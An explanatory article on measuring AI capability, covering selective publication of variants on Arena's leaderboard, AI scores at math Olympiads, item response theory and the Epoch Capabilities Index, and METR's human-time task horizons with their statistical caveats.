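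In a test of what luck alone could do, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069 on the leaderboard run by Arena, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, which is true. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company could have published only the higher-scoring copy, which adds about 6 points on average when the two copies are equal (0.56 × 11).

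The bigger argument was over a simulation. Singh and colleagues summarize it as showing that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their main text they write that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Arena ran its own simulation and got a gain of 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

Arena's figure is easy to check. In an even contest, each vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one rating point changes the chance of winning by 0.00144. If the opponents' ratings are exact and nobody votes for a tie, the standard error after n votes is about 0.5/(0.00144 × √n), or 347/√n, rating points. For 3,000 votes, it is 6.3 points. The best of 50 equal variants would be overrated by about 14 points (2.25 standard errors), and the best of 27 by about 13.

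A gain of 50 points from 20 variants must therefore come mostly from real differences between them. The variants' scores would need a spread of about 27 points, and luck could explain only around 5% of the variance in those scores. If the company released the winner and the site collected fresh votes, about 47 of the 50 points would remain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, distinguishes between luck and real differences in this way and argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

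Arena has the better argument about how much luck matters, but its reply doesn't remove the unfairness. A company that can choose among 27 variants will find one that suits Arena's voters better than a rival with a single entry can. Suiting those voters may not make a model better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues added Arena conversations to a model's training data, its win rate on an automated test designed to resemble Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that a language model judges that test, so the result doesn't show what human voters would do.

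Arena also says that any company can test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it published this policy in March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public response avoided the issue of companies choosing their best score and hiding the rest. Arena has since promised that if a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. If Arena pools these with 3,000 earlier votes, three fifths of the boost from luck will remain when it removes the label. Using only the new votes would remove all of that boost.

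### Three Olympiads

AI systems can solve Olympiad problems. At the 2026 Olympiad, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks, as The Standard reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

It is less clear what the previous year's result showed at the time. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Dawn (2025) called this "a longstanding grand challenge in AI". The contest had only six problems, each worth 7 marks, so the score depended heavily on which problems the organisers had picked.

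The organisers award medals to about half the contestants, so the mark needed for a medal rises when contestants find the paper easier.

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Leading AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 28 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 35 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 42 |

By this measure, 2025 was the unusual year. Human contestants averaged 43.8% of the available marks, up from 38.2% in 2024, according to the Olympiad's official results table, and no year since 2000 has had a higher gold cutoff. Google's AlphaProof system scored 28 marks in 2024, one short of gold, but the same score would have earned gold in 2021, when the cutoff was 24.

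The next table shows which problems accounted for the difference. It gives the average mark out of 7 on each problem for the British team and for a team that placed 38th in 2025 and 57th in 2026. The figures come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) and *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and from the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2025) and its 2026 counterpart.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
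|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Mid-table team, 2025 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Google and OpenAI, 2025 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| UK, 2026 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Mid-table team, 2026 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In 2025 the British team averaged at least 4 marks on each of five problems and scored zero on the sixth. That problem stumped 569 of the 630 contestants, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). In 2026 three problems were hard for both the British and US teams, but none was impossible. The US team, which came second, earned 30 of the 42 available marks on problem 6.

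Two teams are a small sample, and their members changed. Four students sat both papers, and their combined score rose from 98 to 106. They were also a year older, so even this comparison can't separate the difficulty of the papers from the ability of the students.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar view of the 2025 exam from expert ratings. It uses a scale devised by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. In Chen's *MOHS hardness*, a rating of 15 is for the easiest problems that could be the second of a day's three. The six 2025 problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50.

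A problem is most informative when the system might or might not solve it. The 2025 result placed the two new systems between difficulty ratings of 25 and 50, and Epoch AI pointed out that earlier systems were already in that range. Google's Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The new systems had no chance to match AlphaProof because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50.

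This argument assumes that human difficulty is a good guide to difficulty for a language model, and one problem suggests that it isn't always. Problem 1 had a rating of only 5, yet no publicly available model solved it in tests by MathArena, a project that runs models on new contests. People can solve it by noticing that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The Google and OpenAI systems did solve the problem, but they proved this step with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that they just had more time to find this route.

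Epoch AI's main concession is that the new systems were more reliable. The best public model in MathArena's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had four tries at each problem, and each try was selected from 32 draft answers in a knockout. It fully solved the problem rated 25 but got only part marks on the two rated 15. The new systems had one submission each and produced five complete proofs. A system with an 80% chance of solving each of five problems would solve all five about a third of the time, while one with a 98% chance would do so nine times in ten.

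## The Epoch Capabilities Index: estimating ability and difficulty together

A human expert rated the difficulty of the Olympiad problems, and every public model failed one that had a low rating. Item response theory (IRT) doesn't need an expert, because it estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from who got which questions right. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) brought the method to AI by treating AI systems as the test-takers and tasks such as video games as the questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, treats whole benchmarks as the questions, which lets it put hundreds of models on one scale.

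### From answers to abilities

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% for a test-taker one unit above the difficulty, 88% for one two units above, and 27% for one a unit below.

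Suppose four models answer four questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 3 |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 1 |
| Total right | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

We know neither the abilities nor the difficulties, so we guess one set and use it to improve the other. If we start by guessing that all four questions have difficulty 0, A's three right answers give it an ability of 1.10, because σ(1.10) is 75%. B and C get 0, and D gets −1.10. With these abilities, the totals for Q1 and Q4 imply difficulties of −1.24 and +1.24. Those difficulties raise A's ability to 1.28, and after a few more rounds the estimates stop changing. A ends at 1.29, B and C at 0, and D at −1.29, while the questions end at −1.29, 0, 0 and 1.29. A's chances on the four questions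 are now 93%, 78.5%, 78.5% and 50%, which add up to the 3 it got right. In every other row and column, the chances also add up to the number of right answers.

Four questions are far too few for a real test. A's standard error is about 1.2, nearly as large as its lead over B.

B and C get the same ability estimate, even though only C solved the hardest question. When everyone answers the same questions, a model's Rasch ability estimate depends only on how many it gets right, though people often expect IRT to give extra credit for hard questions. C's success on Q4 exactly offsets its failure on an easier question.

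### Discrimination

Some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each question:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Raising a from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a right answer from 73% to 88% for a model one unit above the question's difficulty, and lowers it from 27% to 12% for a model one unit below. Right answers to highly discriminating questions count for more, so two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. *Position* (2025) points this out in arguing that evaluators should say which theory of capability they are using.

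Discrimination varies widely in practice. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fitted this model to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Average discrimination was 1.93 for questions on high-school government and politics, compared with 0.16 for high-school mathematics. Discrimination was zero on 121 of the 270 mathematics questions, so better models were no more likely than worse ones to answer them correctly. Most of the models were open models from an archived leaderboard, and those questions might separate stronger models.

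### Linking two tests

IRT is most useful when models have taken different tests. Suppose that all the questions within each test are equally hard, and that three models get these scores:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | not taken |
| Y | not taken | 50% |
| Z | 50% | 12% |

X's ability is one unit above Test 1's difficulty, and Y's ability equals Test 2's difficulty. Without Z, we could add any number to both Y's ability and Test 2's difficulty without changing the predicted scores, so we couldn't tell whether X or Y was better, however many questions they answered.

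Z links the two tests: its ability is level with the difficulty of Test 1 and two units below that of Test 2, so Test 2 must be two units harder. Y is therefore one unit better than X, despite its lower score, and should get about 88% on Test 1.

Shared questions can link results to a common scale, as shared test-takers can. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), some students sat exams written by AI and others sat exams drawn from standardised tests. Both groups' answers to a pre-test put them on one scale, assuming that their abilities had not changed since. Comparing forecasters who answered different questions also requires a link of this kind.

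Links can also form chains. This table uses scores that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of its index. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for the AIME, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems written by mathematicians.

| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 116 | 82% | 3% | – |
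| GPT-4o mini | 126 | 91% | 7% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 136 | – | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but the three models between them connect their scores. The connection between the first two tests is weak in this small sample because the models tested on both scored near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. The full index has many more benchmarks, which strengthen the connection.

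A simple average cannot use such links. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that averages produce badly wrong rankings when many results are missing and the tests differ in difficulty, while IRT recovers the true order. The paper acknowledges that its simulated data follow the two-parameter model, which gives IRT an advantage it may not have with real benchmarks.

### The index in late 2026

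According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects model m to get on benchmark b:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which is its index value. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b serves as its discrimination. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, developer or computing power.

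Real scores scatter around the expected ones. The index describes this scatter with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, so it never predicts a score above 100%. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation is

2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level when the expected score is 50% (and is unrelated to the sigmoid σ). If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, but only 6 points at 90%. A test of just 25 independent questions would have the same scatter. Ten points is also roughly where Epoch AI's prior assumptions put a typical benchmark, although most benchmarks have far more than 25 questions. The extra scatter allows for models that are better at one benchmark than their general capability would suggest.

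The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The published index value is the average of the plausible values for a model's capability. Its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%, so the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside if the statistical model's assumptions hold. Epoch AI's staff page for *Alexander Barry*, the statistician who leads the work, dates the report on this change of method to November 2026.

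The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Epoch AI settles both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no credible intervals because the other models' intervals describe positions relative to these two. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that the two reference points may change.

A model gets an index value only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because the curve is nearly flat at both ends, where a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 10 points, a single score of 50% determines a model's index value to within about 2 points (one standard deviation). A score of 90% determines it to within 3 points, and a score of 99% to within roughly 10.

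### Equal difficulty, different slopes

Epoch AI explains the slope by comparing WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 145 | 49% | 48% |
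| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The same increase in capability would therefore look much larger to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

Turning the formula around gives the capability that a score p implies:

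C = D + ln(p/(1 − p)) / α

A score of 72% implies an index value of about 150 if it comes from ARC-AGI and 157 if it comes from WeirdML. ARC-AGI gives more precise estimates near its own difficulty, but its scores approach 100% at a lower index value. At an index value of 170, the expected scores are 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML could still show much difference between models.

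### What the original study found

Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with funding from Google DeepMind, where two of the five researchers worked. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used the same formula as the current index but fitted it by least squares, which chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors.

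One capability number per model predicted the scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images, and Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

The researchers also checked the capability estimates against METR's time horizons, which measure difficulty by how long tasks take people. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. This supports combining benchmarks, but such correlations are easy to get when the models span several years because, as Epoch AI notes elsewhere, models released years apart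 differ on almost any task.

Ho and colleagues then used the scale to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate depends on how much extra computing power raises capability, which they could measure in only three families of Llama models. The central estimates from the three families were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, with intervals running from no improvement to fiftyfold.

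### Is progress speeding up?

A common scale should also show whether AI progress is accelerating. Several benchmarks becoming saturated in a row is poor evidence of acceleration, because the benchmarks may have been easy or steep. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time and estimated from the data where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

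In simulations with moderate noise where progress doubled in speed for every model, the method detected the change within two to three months. However, it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. In the real data, the lines met in April 2024, and capabilities rose 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the threshold. Even a result above the threshold would have been weak evidence of an acceleration, because the method produces so many false alarms.

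Epoch AI also found acceleration in later data. The top index value rose about 90% faster from April 2024, and METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The first of these came out in September 2024, five months after the index's estimated acceleration in April, so either the April estimate is imprecise or something else started the acceleration.

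"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as they do for IQ. Stretching the top half of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration without changing the order of the models. The index is therefore better evidence about which of two models is more capable than about how fast the best models are improving.

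Anthropic runs a similar check with its own version of the index, according to an online summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic's values can't be compared with Epoch AI's. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made that model's position less certain.

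### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

Ordinary IRT uses the answer to each question, whereas the index uses one average score per benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose averages because results for individual questions aren't published for many benchmarks.

A benchmark's average scores can't show why its slope is shallow. Suppose that every question in a benchmark has ARC-AGI's steep slope of 0.21, but half have a difficulty of 135 and half 155. Models with abilities of 140, 145 and 150 would then average 39%, 50% and 61%, almost exactly the scores expected on WeirdML. So a shallow slope may mean that each question separates strong models from weak ones poorly, or that each separates them well but the questions differ in difficulty. Results for individual questions would show which explanation is right. They could also expose a question with a wrong answer key, since strong models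 would fail it as often as weak ones.

The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give the same questions about twice the weight, because the fit would count each half as a separate benchmark. The split would not change a fit to results on individual questions.

### Too few models to calibrate on

Tests for people can have huge numbers of test-takers, but a benchmark may have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. Extra questions help to estimate the models' abilities, but estimating the questions' difficulty and discrimination requires more models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that errors in these question estimates fall in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of different models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase N.

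Their remedy is to get more information from each model by using the probabilities that some models can report for each option in a multiple-choice question. A model that puts 60% on the right option can then score 0.6 instead of 0 or 1. In simulations that started with 100 models giving plain answers, adding 50 models that reported probabilities improved the question estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with plain answers. But adding a few plain-answer models to a group that reported probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives the noisier answers equal weight.

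The remedy works less well for the newest models. Many don't provide their probabilities, and a reasoning model generates a long text before its answer, so no single probability for the answer is available right after the question.

Takayama and Shimizu also combined 6,544 model entries from two public sources of MMLU results, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM. Many entries are variants of the same few models and share their strengths and weaknesses, so the usual error formula, which assumes independent entries, may understate the uncertainty.

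The same shortage affects the newest benchmarks in the index. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them and most results lay on the flat part of the curve.

### One kind of ability or several

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and decent evidence supports this as an approximation. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The wide range of the models' release dates probably raises these correlations.

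Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum gave positive weight to every benchmark and captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models.

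The post considers two explanations for the dominant first dimension. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The Claude pattern is mild evidence for the second explanation, since it suggests that Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models equally good at mathematics. Which explanation is correct matters for anyone who uses the index to predict performance on a new kind of task.

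Even a single school subject may need more than one dimension. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, one component accounted for 64% of the variance among high-school psychology questions but only 26% among abstract algebra questions.

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities, and each question a weight for each of them:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d)

In this version, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by either face or voice. Tasks that require every ability at once need a different formula. One example is answering a question about a chart, where good arithmetic doesn't help a model that misreads the numbers.

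One extension of the Epoch index estimates four abilities, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, so that people can be placed on the same scale as models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The four-ability version predicts left-out scores better than a single index does. But the average test-taker had only about six scores for estimating four abilities, and separate runs of the fit disagreed about what the abilities were. The runs agreed on the abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups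 differently from the rest. With so little data, one well-estimated number may be more useful than four uncertain ones, at least for ranking general-purpose models.

### Leaked answers and unequal harnesses

IRT infers difficulty from results, so it can't distinguish an easy question from one whose answer was in the models' training data. If a leak helps every model equally, the benchmark's difficulty estimate will be too low, but the ability estimates will barely change. A leak that helps only some models is worse because it inflates their ability estimates.

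Leaked answers distort the estimates most when the affected model links two tests. Suppose that Z, the model that took both tests in the earlier example, had trained on the answers to Test 2 and scored 50% on it instead of 12%. The tests would then look equally hard, and X would appear one unit better than Y instead of one unit worse, even though neither had seen any answers. Real benchmarks usually have many linking models, which reduces the error, but leaks tend to favour newer models because a model can train only on questions that already exist.

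Differences in harness cause a similar problem. Many scores in the index come from outside sources, and Ho and colleagues say these generally did not use the same harness for every model. A change of harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench from 42% to 78%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the formula would convert a jump like that into a gain of 8 index points. With WeirdML's slope, the gain would be 20 points, as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model's other scores would reduce the error, unless they too came from a favourable harness. Epoch AI lists like-for-like scores among the things the method still needs.

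Takayama and Shimizu measured the effect of test conditions directly by comparing the 22 models that appeared in both of their sources. These models generally had higher estimated abilities in the HELM results. Much of the gap came from scoring, because HELM gives a model full marks for picking the right option, even if it was only 60% sure. Converting the other source's probabilities into choices brought the average scores much closer together, but the remaining differences varied in size and direction from model to model, so no single correction would remove them.

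### Ranking without a curve

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, drop the sigmoid altogether. Their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation, adapts the idea behind PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if highly ranked pages link to it. A model earns credit by solving hard questions, and a question counts as hard if strong models fail it:

model's score ∝ sum over the questions it solved of (question's difficulty ÷ number of models that solved it)

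question's difficulty ∝ sum over the models that failed it of (model's score ÷ number of questions that model failed)

The computer repeats these two steps until the numbers settle, mixing in a small equal share for everyone so that they always do.

The method's advantages are speed, stability and agreement with human judgments of difficulty. On 30 models and 35,550 questions, it finished in 0.006 seconds, while the Rasch model took half an hour and the two-parameter model over an hour. When the researchers removed half the models at random, the order of the remaining ones hardly changed. They also asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. The method agreed with the majority on 90% of pairs, compared with 63% for a count of how many models failed each question and 50% to 53% for three versions of IRT.

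The IRT figures are suspiciously low, since guessing would get 50%. When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks questions by how many models failed them, so its agreement should have matched the 63% for the simple count, apart from ties. The gap suggests a problem with the fitting or the treatment of ties.

Agreement with human measures of difficulty may also be the wrong test of these estimates. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to six datasets, each with results from more than 4,000 models. The resulting difficulty estimates had little connection with most human measures, such as school grade or expert ratings. They did predict which questions would be hard for a family of models left out of the fit, which is what an evaluator needs.

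The two methods also give credit differently. In the table of four models, Empirical Interaction Propagation would put C first, ahead of A, because only C solved the question that A got wrong. The Rasch model puts C level with B. If C understood something the others didn't, the first ranking is better, but if C guessed, that ranking rewards luck. Zhang and colleagues report a similar case: a very small model with 20% accuracy ranked above another with 30% because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions instead of 2.4%. Many of the questions were multiple choice, so guessing could explain some of that difference.

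As published, the method also can't replace the Epoch index. It counts questions a model never attempted as failures, so it needs a complete table of results and can't link models that took different tests.

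## METR's time horizon: measuring difficulty by human working time

The Epoch index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, so its points have no meaning outside the index. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead pays skilled people to do each task and measures its difficulty by how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Because task difficulty doesn't depend on model scores, METR can place even tasks that no model has solved on the scale, and can fit each model separately.

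According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

### From working times to a horizon

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

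METR then fits a curve to each model's passes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply P falls each time t doubles. This formula is the item response curve with human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would have a 23% chance of succeeding at a 240-minute task. The task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2).

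| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 35% |
| 240 minutes | 23% |
| 480 minutes | 14% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This model would reach 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 18 seconds. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

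Because METR fits one smooth curve to all tasks, a better record on easy tasks can lower the horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve gives failures on very easy tasks almost no probability, so Claude's real failures on them had forced a shallower curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

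### Redrawing the tasks

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates how the result might have varied with a different selection of tasks. The suite groups similar tasks into about 80 families, such as crosswords of different sizes. The bootstrap draws 80 families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some come up two or three times and about 37% don't come up at all. Within each drawn family it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws the model's attempts. It then refits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

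The computer draws whole families because a model that can make a 3×3 crossword can probably make a 5×5 one too. Treating the two tasks as independent would make the interval too narrow, as it did for the DROP questions that shared a passage. For a similar reason, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times.

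If a model's horizon is in the middle of the suite's range, there are plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and losing a few families hardly moves the curve. Opus 4.6's horizon was near the top of the range. When a redraw leaves out the long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to bring the curve down to 50%, and the estimated horizon rises sharply. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

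### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks. People need 3 seconds for one of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, and eight hours for another, making a trading simulator run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips. The researchers drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and tested 13 models released since 2019.

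Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long, which corresponds to a slope of 0.6, as in the example above. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

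The tasks soon became too easy for the models. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's results on new, harder tasks that November. They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, and five doublings in 20 months is one every four months. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached only about 6 hours. (This comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different sets of tasks.)

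In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. After the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra wrote that the software forecasts already felt much too conservative. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, so the jump that led Cotra to reconsider may have been partly noise.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes open-ended tasks that METR also added, which call for judgement. One asked models to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the results and found none good enough to use, but the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to predict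 how fast models will improve on them.

### Errors in the human times

METR fits the curve as if each human time were exact, but it estimates that only 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if error has lengthened its time, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

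METR tried two corrections. The first, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. For the second, METR added extra random error to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the main set of tasks, and METR averaged only the successful times. Those who failed would probably have needed longer, so the recorded times may be too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

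The trend is much more certain than the horizons. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are twice too long, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. Only a percentage error that varies with task length can change it. METR could have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. The human times for the new tasks in the November report are mostly estimates, so the figure of 27 hours is less certain than the doubling time.

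### Hard for people, hard for models

METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured all of the difficulty, GPT-5 would have close to a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, and six attempts at one task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all had the same result, whereas the curve predicts about 60%.

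Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

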